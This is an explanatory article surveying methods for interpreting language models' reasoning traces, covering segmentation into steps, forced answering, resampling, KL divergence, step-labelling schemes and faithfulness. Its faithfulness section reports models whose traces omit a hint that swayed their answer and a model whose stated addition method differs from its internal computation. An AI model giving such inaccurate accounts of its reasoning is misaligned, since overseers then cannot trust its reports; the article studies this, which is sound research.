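# Methods for explaining the step-by-step reasoning of language models: what each explains and how each intervenes

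## What is a reasoning trace, and what can be explained about it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, and early models answered most questions immediately. Researchers then found that a prompt such as "let's think step by step" made the models write out intermediate steps, and that many answers improved. Developers now train models to write such steps regardless of the prompt. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, reports large gains in mathematics and symbolic logic, much smaller gains elsewhere, and worse results on some tasks.

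The steps are in ordinary language, so they look like an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers disagree about whether they are, and use a growing set of methods to try to settle the question by measurement. Much of this work uses models with openly available weights. Many commercial systems show only a summary of the trace. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) notes this about OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

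### How a model writes a trace

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one new token, it runs all the tokens so far through a stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. Each token has a vector of numbers, its activation, which every layer updates. Part of the update comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then mixes in information from them in proportion to the weights. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary.

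The scores become probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. A token *i* with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 66% and 34% at 0.6, the temperature that *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses in its experiments. Near zero, the model picks the most likely token every time. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can produce a different trace on each run.

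The model then appends the new token to the text and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where S₀ is the user's question, M is the model together with its random draw, and ⊕ means "append". Only the growing sequence S passes from one cycle to the next. In practice models keep a cache of earlier intermediate results to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the situation to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think a little and add one word.

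The written words help because a single pass has a fixed depth. A network with 48 layers can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence, each using the previous result. Pan and colleagues describe written steps as an external memory that gets around this limit. The model writes down an intermediate result, and later passes retrieve it through attention. However, later computation may ignore a step altogether, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes. The words may also matter less than the extra computation they allow, since every added token brings its own column of activations. According to *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), meaningless filler tokens can sometimes replace the content of the reasoning.

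### An example, and why older tools do not fit it

Bogdan and colleagues print a trace for the question of how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. In shortened form it runs like this:

1. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits.
2. The number has five digits, so it has 5 × 4 = 20 bits.
3. But a leading zero might affect the count.
4. Alternatively, convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there.
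5. In decimal the number is 419,430.
6. That lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288.
7. So the number has 19 bits.

The correct answer is 19, because the digit 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero does not count. Including that zero gives 20, which is an easy mistake.

Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, developed many of its tools on single forward passes. A researcher gives the model a short prompt and follows the activations through the layers to work out how they lead to one output token. Bogdan and colleagues consider this approach too fine-grained for a model that takes its own output as input. They study a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 48 layers and 1,920 attention heads, whose traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A trace of that length involves about 200,000 activation vectors (one per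 token per layer) and roughly 17 billion attention weights.

More computing power might make the size manageable, but the random draws are a deeper problem. Each pass is deterministic, but between passes the model randomly picks one of many possible continuations, and everything after that depends on the pick. Bogdan and colleagues had the model rewrite line 4. Of five listed alternatives, two led to the right answer and three to a wrong one. One of the three that failed began with the fact that resolves the puzzle, that 6 is 0110. A complete account of the pass that produced the word "Alternatively" would explain why that word was likely at that point, but not what the answer would have been without it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers should study the whole distribution of traces that a prompt can lead to, and that a single trace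 is too little evidence for causal claims.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that most current methods analyse activations one token at a time, whereas a piece of reasoning usually spans many words. Anyone who wants to explain line 5 must therefore first decide which words to treat as a single unit.

### What counts as a step

The seven lines above are a selection from the original trace, which has 74 sentences before the model settles on its answer. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine separate steps. But this rule has odd results. "Wait, is that always the case?" and "So, the number is:" each count as one step, just as the sentence that arrives at 20 bits does.

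Tokens are the finest unit. We can try to explain the "20" in line 2 by itself, but after "5 × 4 =" the next token is almost fully determined, so the interesting choice comes earlier. Paragraphs are a more popular unit. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) finds that the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line (a double newline in the raw text). This works less well for models that use single newlines or few line breaks. *Reasoning Jury* also requires a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark before the blank line, which avoids some bad cuts in code and algebra.

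*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested whether blank lines mark real breaks in the reasoning, using 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the text moved on to something new after each blank line. It did in 33.5% of cases in one collection and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% for comparisons within a single paragraph. So paragraphs rarely change subject, but about two thirds of the blank lines fall in the middle of a continuing thought. A paragraph that stays on one subject can still merge distinct steps. For example, one that works out five products and adds them up contains six calculations, any of which could be wrong.

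*ReasoningFlow* (2026) has a language model divide the trace under rules that follow the argument more than the punctuation. For example, a heading alone is not a unit, and an equation stays with the explanation of its symbols. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let the user define the units. In their own experiments, they split the trace at blank lines. To save computation, they then merge neighbouring paragraphs until at most 100 units remain, so a trace of 140 paragraphs becomes 60 single paragraphs and 40 pairs. Belkhiter and colleagues, who survey the options, conclude that definitions of a unit vary with the model, the problem and the aim of the research.

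The choice of unit affects the results. If lines 1 and 2 form one step, deleting that step removes both the rule about four bits and the wrong total. If they are separate steps, a method may find that only one of them matters. Scores from studies with different units are therefore hard to compare directly.

### Measuring what a step does to the answer

Many methods require knowing what the model would answer partway through a trace. The simplest way to find out is forced answering, which means cutting the trace short, appending a phrase that prompts an answer, and seeing what the model writes. Bogdan and colleagues append "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of an answer box, and repeat this 100 times at every sentence to get a distribution of answers for each point in the trace. Belkhiter and colleagues force an answer after every paragraph to find the first paragraph after which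 the model answers correctly.

To turn two such distributions into a single number, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution P before a step and a distribution Q after it, the formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. Suppose that before line 6 the forced answers split evenly between 19 and 20, and that after line 6 the model answers 19 in 90% of cases. Then

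D = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

If the step had changed nothing, the divergence would be 0, and a small shift to 60% would give only 0.02. The divergence ignores direction, so a step that pushed the model to 90% for the wrong answer would also score 0.51. It is also not symmetric, and swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.37. If an answer occurs before the step but never in the sample taken after it, the formula divides by zero, so estimates from 100 samples need some correction for answers that happen not to appear.

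Forced answering shows what the model would answer now, which can differ from the answer it would reach by finishing the trace. After line 4, the model has a good plan but has not yet calculated anything, so a forced answer does not reflect the plan's value. Bogdan and colleagues report that the technique misses the importance of this sentence. The alternative is to let the model finish. A complete continuation from a chosen point is a rollout, and generating many rollouts from the same point is resampling. Resampling takes far more compute than forced answering because each sample requires the whole remainder of the trace instead of a few tokens.

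### What a method explains and what it changes

Methods for explaining traces differ in what they explain and in what, if anything, they change to find it out. The table illustrates the possibilities using the seven-line trace.

| | Possible answer | Applied to the example |
|---|---|---|
| **What it explains** | The final answer | Why did the model answer 19 and not 20? |
| | A later step | Which earlier lines led to the conversion in line 5? |
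| | When the answer forms | From which line on could one get 19 out of the model? |
| | Whether a step is used | Does line 7 depend on the number in line 5? |
| | The role of a step | Is line 4 a plan, a calculation or a check? |
| | The internal computation | How does the network arrive at 419,430? |
| **What it changes** | Nothing | Read the text, or record activations during the run |
| | The text | Put a different number in line 5 |
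| | The sampling | Cut the trace after line 3 and generate 100 rollouts |
| | The attention | Stop all later tokens from attending to line 2 |
| | The activations | Add a vector to the activations at line 3 |
| | The weights | Train the model to unlearn the rule in line 1 |

The choice of what to explain is partly independent of the choice of how to intervene. One can study the final answer by editing the text, resampling or changing the weights, and the results may differ because each intervention disturbs the model differently. Methods that change nothing take little compute and leave the model's behaviour intact, but they cannot show that what they find affects that behaviour. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activations, and *Computation, Not Memory* stresses that it can be highly accurate even if the model never uses that information.

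Interventions can establish that a step influences the answer, but an edited trace may contain text that the model would never have produced. If an experimenter writes a false number into line 5 and the answer changes, the number may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to strange input. Barez and colleagues call separating these two explanations an open challenge. Resampling avoids the problem because the model writes the replacement itself, but it gives the experimenter less control over the content.

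A question about a step can also concern one trace or many. Wei and colleagues distinguish causes inside the network, causes across the distribution of possible traces, and causes within one given trace. For a single trace, the question is how much the presence of line 5 raises the probability of line 7 exactly as the model wrote it. The answer is useful to someone trying to understand one puzzling output, but it does not show whether the model would have reached 19 by another route.

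### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two properties, which Wei and colleagues distinguish. A trace can be faithful because it reports the hidden computation behind the answer, or because its steps contribute to the answer, and it can have one of these properties without the other.

Barez and colleagues are concerned with the report. They count a trace as faithful if it gives a correct, possibly simplified, causal account of how the model produced its output, and they name four conditions:

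- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should matter. If one can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion must really rest on the stated steps, and not on, say, a hint in the prompt that the trace passes over.
- **Completeness.** The trace must disclose every critical factor, though not every internal operation.
- **Soundness.** The steps must meet the standards of good reasoning.

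The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It first says soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then treats all four conditions as jointly necessary. The first position seems right, because a model that only multiplied five by four would report its computation faithfully by writing "20 bits".

Barez and colleagues apply a weaker standard to traces they call "causal", whose written steps correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer. A causal trace may still leave out other important influences. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly describes reasoning as paths of influence. Influence runs from the prompt through the trace to the answer when reasoning is faithful, but bypasses the trace when it is unfaithful. The paper tests whether the trace determines the answer, whether the prompt adds little once the trace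 is known, and whether disturbing the trace changes the answer.

A reasoning step can drive the answer without describing the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A simple program can compute each number from the ones before it and append the result to its input. The program needs the numbers up to 14 to compute 42, but the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how it obtained 42, because the list doesn't include the rule for combining them. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would work just as well, but a human reader would misunderstand every entry. Such a list could plausibly pass all the tests in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which measure influence rather than meaning.

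Real models show the milder version of this gap. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some of the network's features acted like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, while others calculated. When the model was asked how it got the result, its output described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Similarly, later lines in the base-16 trace can use 419,430 however the network obtained it. Barez and colleagues attribute the gap to a general cause, which is that a network computes along many paths at once while a sentence can follow only one of them.

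Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue instead that because any sentence must leave things out, an omission shows that a trace is incomplete, but the trace may still be true. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time, and a common test counts such traces as unfaithful. They then tested the same traces in other ways. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. When they made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn individual steps, at least half of the traces that they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. The hint test checks whether a trace reports the hint, while the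 other two check whether the trace's content contributes to the answer, so one trace can fail the first test and pass the others.

Most of these verdicts concern a whole trace or a whole model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that such verdicts do not show what any particular step does.

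## What can be learned by labelling the steps in the text?

The simplest way to study a trace is to read it and label what each step does, without intervening on the model. For example, a step may recall a fact, express doubt about an earlier one or start the reasoning over. Because traces can be hundreds of sentences long, researchers usually have a second language model do most of the labelling. They can then compare thousands of traces and, in experiments, report which kinds of step matter instead of listing individual sentences.

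### Eight kinds of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues use eight categories and report many of their results by category. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels. All the examples below except the last come from the base-16 trace.

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem | "Okay, so I have this problem…" |
| Plan generation | Chooses what to do | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
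| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or a detail of the problem | "2¹⁹ = 524,288" |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates symbols | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self checking | Verifies earlier steps | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
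| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" |

Active computation makes up 32.7% of the sentences in their 20 traces, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%.

The category names describe the sentences only loosely. The sentence "Wait, let me check my calculations again" counts as self checking, but the nine sentences that then redo the arithmetic count as active computation. "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" counts as plan generation, although it explains a discrepancy and plans nothing. Results about plan generation therefore also cover some sentences that do no planning.

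### Labelling the links as well

Labelling each sentence separately doesn't show how the sentences relate, so *ReasoningFlow* labels the connections too. This turns the trace into a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which every arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one, so no path can loop back. A step can have several incoming arrows.

There are eight types of step. Reasoning covers deduction and calculation, planning covers statements of what to do next, and reflection covers opinions about earlier steps, such as "This is confusing." The other five are fact (knowledge from outside the problem), restatement, assumption, example and conclusion (a provisional or final answer).

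The 14 types of link fall into four families:

- Five show where a step comes from: *infer* (from a premise to its result), *execute* (from a plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact* and *exemplify*.
- Four lead to a plan: *proceed* (from whatever motivates the plan), *verify* (from a step to the plan to check it), *decompose* (from a plan to a part of it) and *backtrack* (from a plan to an alternative).
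- Three lead from a step to a remark about it: *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain*.
- *Support* and *attack* join statements that agree or conflict, often across a long distance.

The annotator's aim is to find the smallest set of earlier steps that a reader would need in order to judge the new one. Here is how the definitions apply to five steps of the base-16 trace, next to GPT-4o's label for the corresponding sentence:

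| Step | Type | Incoming links | Category in Bogdan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits. | Fact | None | Fact retrieval |
| B. Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. | Conclusion | *Infer* from A and the question | Active computation |
| C. Alternatively, convert the number to decimal and count the bits from there. | Planning | *Verify* from B | Plan generation |
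| D. In decimal the number is 419,430. | Reasoning | *Execute* from C, *infer* from the question | Result consolidation |
| E. So the number has 19 bits. | Conclusion | *Infer* from D, *attack* from B | Active computation |

The last column labels B and E only as computations. The graph also shows that E contradicts B, and that the mistaken total in B is not a premise of E.

Four researchers annotated 31 traces (2,100 steps) by hand, two working independently on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.885 for step types and 0.919 for links. One researcher had already divided the traces into steps, so these figures do not measure disagreement about where a step begins.

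Language models then annotated 1,260 traces (247,700 steps) from five models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate questions. These annotations are less reliable than the human ones. Measured against the human annotations, the best model had an F1 score of 0.865 for step types but only 0.646 for links. For links, F1 combines the share of reported links that are right with the share of real links that the annotator finds. A person who corrected 30 finished graphs agreed with far more of the links (0.869), but someone who starts from a finished graph will probably leave doubtful links in place. I would trust the averages below more than any single link.

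### What the graphs show

Reasoning models write similar traces. *ReasoningFlow* counts how often each combination of step, link and step occurs, and compares models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The divergence is 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which have no special training for long reasoning, and 0.010 between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Traces differ more between tasks than between models. Debate traces link one plan to the next, while science traces more often confirm a whole answer.

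The models also check individual steps more often than whole answers (19.1 versus 6.1 times per trace). Earlier research concentrated on checks of the whole answer, most of which end by repeating that answer. Checks of individual steps seem more useful. When one led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original statements were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. The models' remarks about earlier steps also give some indication of whether those steps are correct. Of the steps with a positive remark, 78.1% were correct, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain remark and 45.6% of those with a negative one.

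The most surprising result is that most faulty steps were not used to reach any answer. A language model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, given the steps it drew on. Averaged over three reasoning models and two sets of problems, 79.6% of the steps judged faulty were not used to reach an answer, 6.0% were used to reach a correct answer and 14.4% a wrong one. In a manual check of 30 unused errors, 12 belonged to approaches that the reasoning model abandoned and 10 to steps that it soon corrected. Three looked unused only because the annotation lacked a link.

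This result has some weaknesses. About a fifth of the flagged errors that people inspected were not errors. When GPT-5.1 replaced the original annotator on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of unused errors hardly changed (89.7% against 89.3%), but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The pattern for models without reasoning training is also unclear. On the mathematics problems, 33.7% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors went unused, compared with 90.0% of DeepSeek-V3's, although the paper describes both rates as low. The main finding still looks solid for reasoning models, and it means that counting errors is a poor way to judge a long trace.

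### Stages, trees and episodes

Other schemes are coarser. DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology, a study by Marjanović and colleagues, divides a trace into four stages: the model defines the problem, works out a first solution, reconsiders it one or more times, and decides on a final answer. ReJump, by Zeng and colleagues, arranges paragraphs in a tree and marks where the model verifies or backtracks.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool called LCoT2Tree to turn a reasoning trace into a tree. A language model first condenses the trace into a numbered outline. The tool then cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the language model matches each piece to a point in the outline. The language model also labels each piece as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification of the one before. A piece that moves on to a later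 point in the outline is placed below the previous piece, while a piece that returns to the same or an earlier point starts a new branch.

Under the four stages, A and B in the example above would be part of the first solution, and C to E would be part of the reconsideration. A tree could put the two calculations on separate branches. But a node in a tree has only one parent, so E could not connect to both the calculation that supports it and the answer it overturns.

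Another approach takes its labels from research on how people solve problems. Alan Schoenfeld developed episode theory from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), the theory separates what solvers know from how they use it, and originally had six kinds of episode: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore and verify. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) use these six along with "monitor", which was added to the theory later, and "answer", which they added themselves. GPT-5 matched human labels on 86% of a test set of 7,067 sentences, and then labelled 410,991 sentences by 15 models.

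The traces of reasoning models tend to begin with reading, analysis and planning, move to implementation in the middle, and include more verification towards the end. DeepSeek-R1 uses 36% of its tokens for implementation, 9% for exploration and 10% for verification, compared with 64%, 0.2% and 4% for Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output has nearly the same mix as DeepSeek-R1, so a small model can reproduce the mix of steps of a much larger one without necessarily matching its ability. The steps that follow exploration may be more informative than this mix. Correct solutions more often move from exploration to monitoring or new analysis, while incorrect ones tend to continue calculating or stop.

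### Predicting success from structure

If structure reflects the quality of reasoning, it should help predict whether an answer is right. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network to make this prediction from their trees, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It beat a predictor that used only the length of the trace by 5.6 percentage points on average. The gain reached 15 points on MMLU-Pro, a test across many academic subjects, but stayed below 2 points on programming problems. Both very heavy and very light branching were associated with wrong answers.

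The trees also differ between models. On the same set of mathematics problems, a classifier could tell a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from Grok-3-mini with 93% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 68% when distinguishing the same DeepSeek model from DeepSeek-R1, the model it was distilled from. The result for Grok may be compatible with the similarity that *ReasoningFlow* found, because Grok was not among the models in that study and counts of small combinations don't capture the overall shape of a tree.

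Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the tree with a graph and merged steps that repeat one another. Their predictor uses only the graph's structure, not the words. On science questions, it correctly classified 70.5% of one model's answers, compared with 68.2% for the tree method and 65.9% for length. In a separate test of individual steps, the graphs identified 66.5% of the redundant ones but only 7 to 8% of those with a full or partial error. Banfi and colleagues explain that redundancy depends on how a step relates to its neighbours, whereas an error usually lies in the step's content. For example, "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 25" can occupy the same place in a graph.

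### Correct answers, invalid steps

Reading the content is only a partial remedy, because a step can be wrong without looking wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this with artificial word problems, using a program that records every quantity and what it depends on. One problem involves a salt marsh with 21 manatees, each of which has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut). The number of organs per manatee is glands plus ilea. A step that adds manatees to ilea gets the same total, because the number of manatees happens to equal the number of glands per manatee, but the program rejects it. A label such as "reasoning" or "active computation" would fit both the correct step and the incorrect one.

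The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of form and arithmetic, and nearly all of those that passed used the wrong quantity somewhere. These models rarely write steps that don't lead to the answer, so their errors occur in steps that do lead to it far more often than errors in the long traces of *ReasoningFlow*.

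Puduppully and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training traces. In one version, they scrambled the first 30% of the sentences into an unreadable block and left the rest intact. The model trained on these traces never wrote a valid one, yet it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. The scrambled block still contained names and numbers that the model could use. In another version, the traces came from unrelated problems. That model solved 82% of problems within the training range, while the model without traces solved 88%, so the unrelated traces apparently didn't help.

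Text that reads like careful planning may also reflect only the style of the training examples. When models learned from solutions with no unnecessary steps, 99.9% of their own traces for 15-operation problems had none either, as if the models had worked out in advance what the question required. When the training solutions computed every quantity in the problem, that share fell to 40%. The models are tiny, and an invalid trace does not rule out sound computation inside the network.

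Labelling the steps can show what kinds of text a model writes, in what order, and which earlier statements a reader would need in order to accept a later one. Labels don't reveal whether the model's output depended on those statements, and the links in *ReasoningFlow* correspond poorly to those that researchers find by blocking attention. In the base-16 trace, the label "plan generation" applies to both the decision to convert to decimal and "Let me compute each term". To find out which of them changed the answer, researchers have to remove each one and let the model continue.

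## Which steps change the final answer?

Researchers can test whether a step changed the answer by resampling from the point just before it and comparing the final answers with those from rollouts that keep the step.

### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a token-by-token version of the method to study uncertainty. Most measures of a model's confidence are taken at the end of the response, when the earlier text has almost determined the answer. For example, a model that has written that the current year is 2021 will confidently name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, even if it nearly wrote 2024.

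The experiments used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, mostly with a prompt to think step by step. The model first wrote a base response, taking the most probable token each time. At every position, the researchers then tried each token (up to ten) that had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of answers at position *t* is

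oₜ = Σ_w p(w) · oₜ,w

where p(w) is the probability of token *w* at that position and oₜ,w is the distribution of answers among the continuations that start with *w*.

One physics question had the answer 8.9 m/s². The model wrote an equation that gives 8.9, but then began the result with "9", which had a probability of 54%, instead of "8", which had 29%. It went on to write 9.8, and the distribution collapsed onto the wrong answer. In another case, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" for Mia Sara, whose birth year is 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some forks looked trivial. In a word problem about costs, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by". (The correct answer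 was 21.)

A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on academic multiple-choice questions, 27% on school mathematics and none on a simple puzzle about flipping coins. Many of the clearest forks were tokens with a high probability, so the forks were not all caused by the model producing an unlikely token.

The chance of drawing at least one less likely token also grows over the course of a response. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that a whole response would contain no token that drastically shifts the answers, such as from an even split to about 92 to 8. The average for each task was between 13% and 33%.

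### Replacing a whole sentence

This analysis took about a million tokens per response, even though GPT-3.5's responses were short. Bogdan and colleagues adapted it to reasoning models by resampling at each sentence, which cut the number of positions in their traces by a factor of about 29. They ran a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. They left out the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

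Their main measure, counterfactual importance, takes four steps for a sentence Sᵢ:

1. Cut the trace just before Sᵢ and generate 100 rollouts. Each begins with a new sentence Tᵢ and runs to a final answer A′.
2. Cut the trace just after Sᵢ and generate 100 rollouts, each with a final answer A.
3. From the first set, keep only the rollouts in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8.
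4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

The filter in step 3 removes rollouts in which the model writes much the same sentence anyway. If 95 of the 100 rollouts begin with the same calculation as the original, the two distributions will be nearly identical even if the calculation is indispensable. Removing those 95 leaves a comparison between having the calculation and having something else in its place. But that comparison rests on only five answers, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

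The threshold of 0.8 is also somewhat arbitrary. It is the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements automatically count as different. Sentences with similar wording can have different meanings, and the filter may treat "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 25" as the same sentence. The filter checks only the first new sentence, so the original idea can return later in the rollout. Macar and colleagues address this problem in their follow-up work.

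### Why forced answers favour calculations

Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of each sentence by forced answering, and found that active computation had the largest effect. With full rollouts, plan generation and uncertainty management had much larger effects than active computation and fact retrieval. They found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Llama.

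The base-16 trace shows why. Forcing an answer right after line 4 misses the value of the plan to convert the number to decimal. After lines 5 and 6 calculate the decimal number and place it between two powers of two, a forced answer can be 19, so the credit goes to the calculations.

Now suppose we let the model finish its reasoning. If we delete line 6, the model will almost certainly make the same comparison again, because it has just computed 419,430 to count bits. If we delete line 4, it may never start on the conversion. In the actual trace, the proportion of rollouts that reached the right answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13, which proposes the conversion.

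Forced answering finds the point at which the model can give an answer, which is what someone needs to know to stop it early. To understand why the model succeeded, it is usually necessary to use resampling, which finds where the trace could have gone differently. The ranking of categories is an average over only 20 traces, from problems chosen because the model's success was uncertain. On problems that a model nearly always solves, even a good plan has little room to change the answer.

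### Importance as advantage

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the same kind of change with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Choose an outcome, such as a correct final answer. The value V(s) of a partial trace *s* is the probability that a rollout from *s* ends in that outcome. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model has added the step *a*. The advantage of the step is the difference:

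A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The outcome can be either the correct answer or the answer the original trace reached. The second version, called self-advantage, is suited to explaining why the model answered as it did. The results below use self-advantage unless they refer to correctness.

In the earlier example, a step moved the answers from an even split between 19 and 20 to 90% for 19. The KL divergence was about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the advantage towards 19 was 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The table compares this case with four others.

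| Answers before the step | Answers after the step | KL divergence | Advantage towards 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19: 50%, 20: 50% | 19: 90%, 20: 10% | 0.51 | +0.40 |
| 19: 50%, 20: 50% | 19: 10%, 20: 90% | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| 19: 50%, 20: 50% | 19: 60%, 20: 40% | 0.02 | +0.10 |
| 19: 89%, 20: 11% | 19: 99%, 20: 1% | 0.17 | +0.10 |
| 19: 50%, 20: 40%, 18: 10% | 19: 50%, 20: 10%, 18: 40% | 0.42 | 0 |

Advantage shows whether a step makes 19 more or less likely, which the KL divergence does not, but it treats all other answers as the same. In the last row, the step replaces one wrong answer with another, so its advantage is zero. This does not matter when the goal is to explain why the model succeeds, but advantage misses the relevant change when the goal is to explain why the model now tends to answer 18. As the third and fourth rows show, the KL divergence also gives much more weight to a shift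 that nearly eliminates an answer, while advantage treats every ten-point gain alike.

The two measures can also use different baselines. Counterfactual importance compares a step with different steps, whereas advantage compares it with everything the model might write at that point, including the same step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* proves a simple relation between the two baselines. If the model writes step *a* with probability π, then the advantage over all *other* steps is

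A(s, a) / (1 − π).

Suppose the model writes the step in half of the rollouts from the earlier point. If 90% of those rollouts end in 19, only 10% of the rest can do so for the overall value to be 50%. The gain over other steps is therefore 0.40 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80, rather than 0.40. The KL divergence against the same alternatives would be 1.76. The researchers did not measure this version because it requires deciding which steps count as different.

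A step with a low advantage can still be necessary. At the extreme, a step that the model is certain to write has an advantage of zero. For example, when a model reliably evaluates a logical expression piece by piece, each piece is needed for the answer, but none of them changes the probability of getting it right.

### Telling a jump from noise

Both measures rely on estimates from a limited number of rollouts. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, the proportion observed in S rollouts has a standard error of √(0.25 / S), or 5 percentage points for S = 100 and 9 for S = 30. The difference between the proportions in two sets of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 7 points, so an apparent change of 10 points may well be due to chance.

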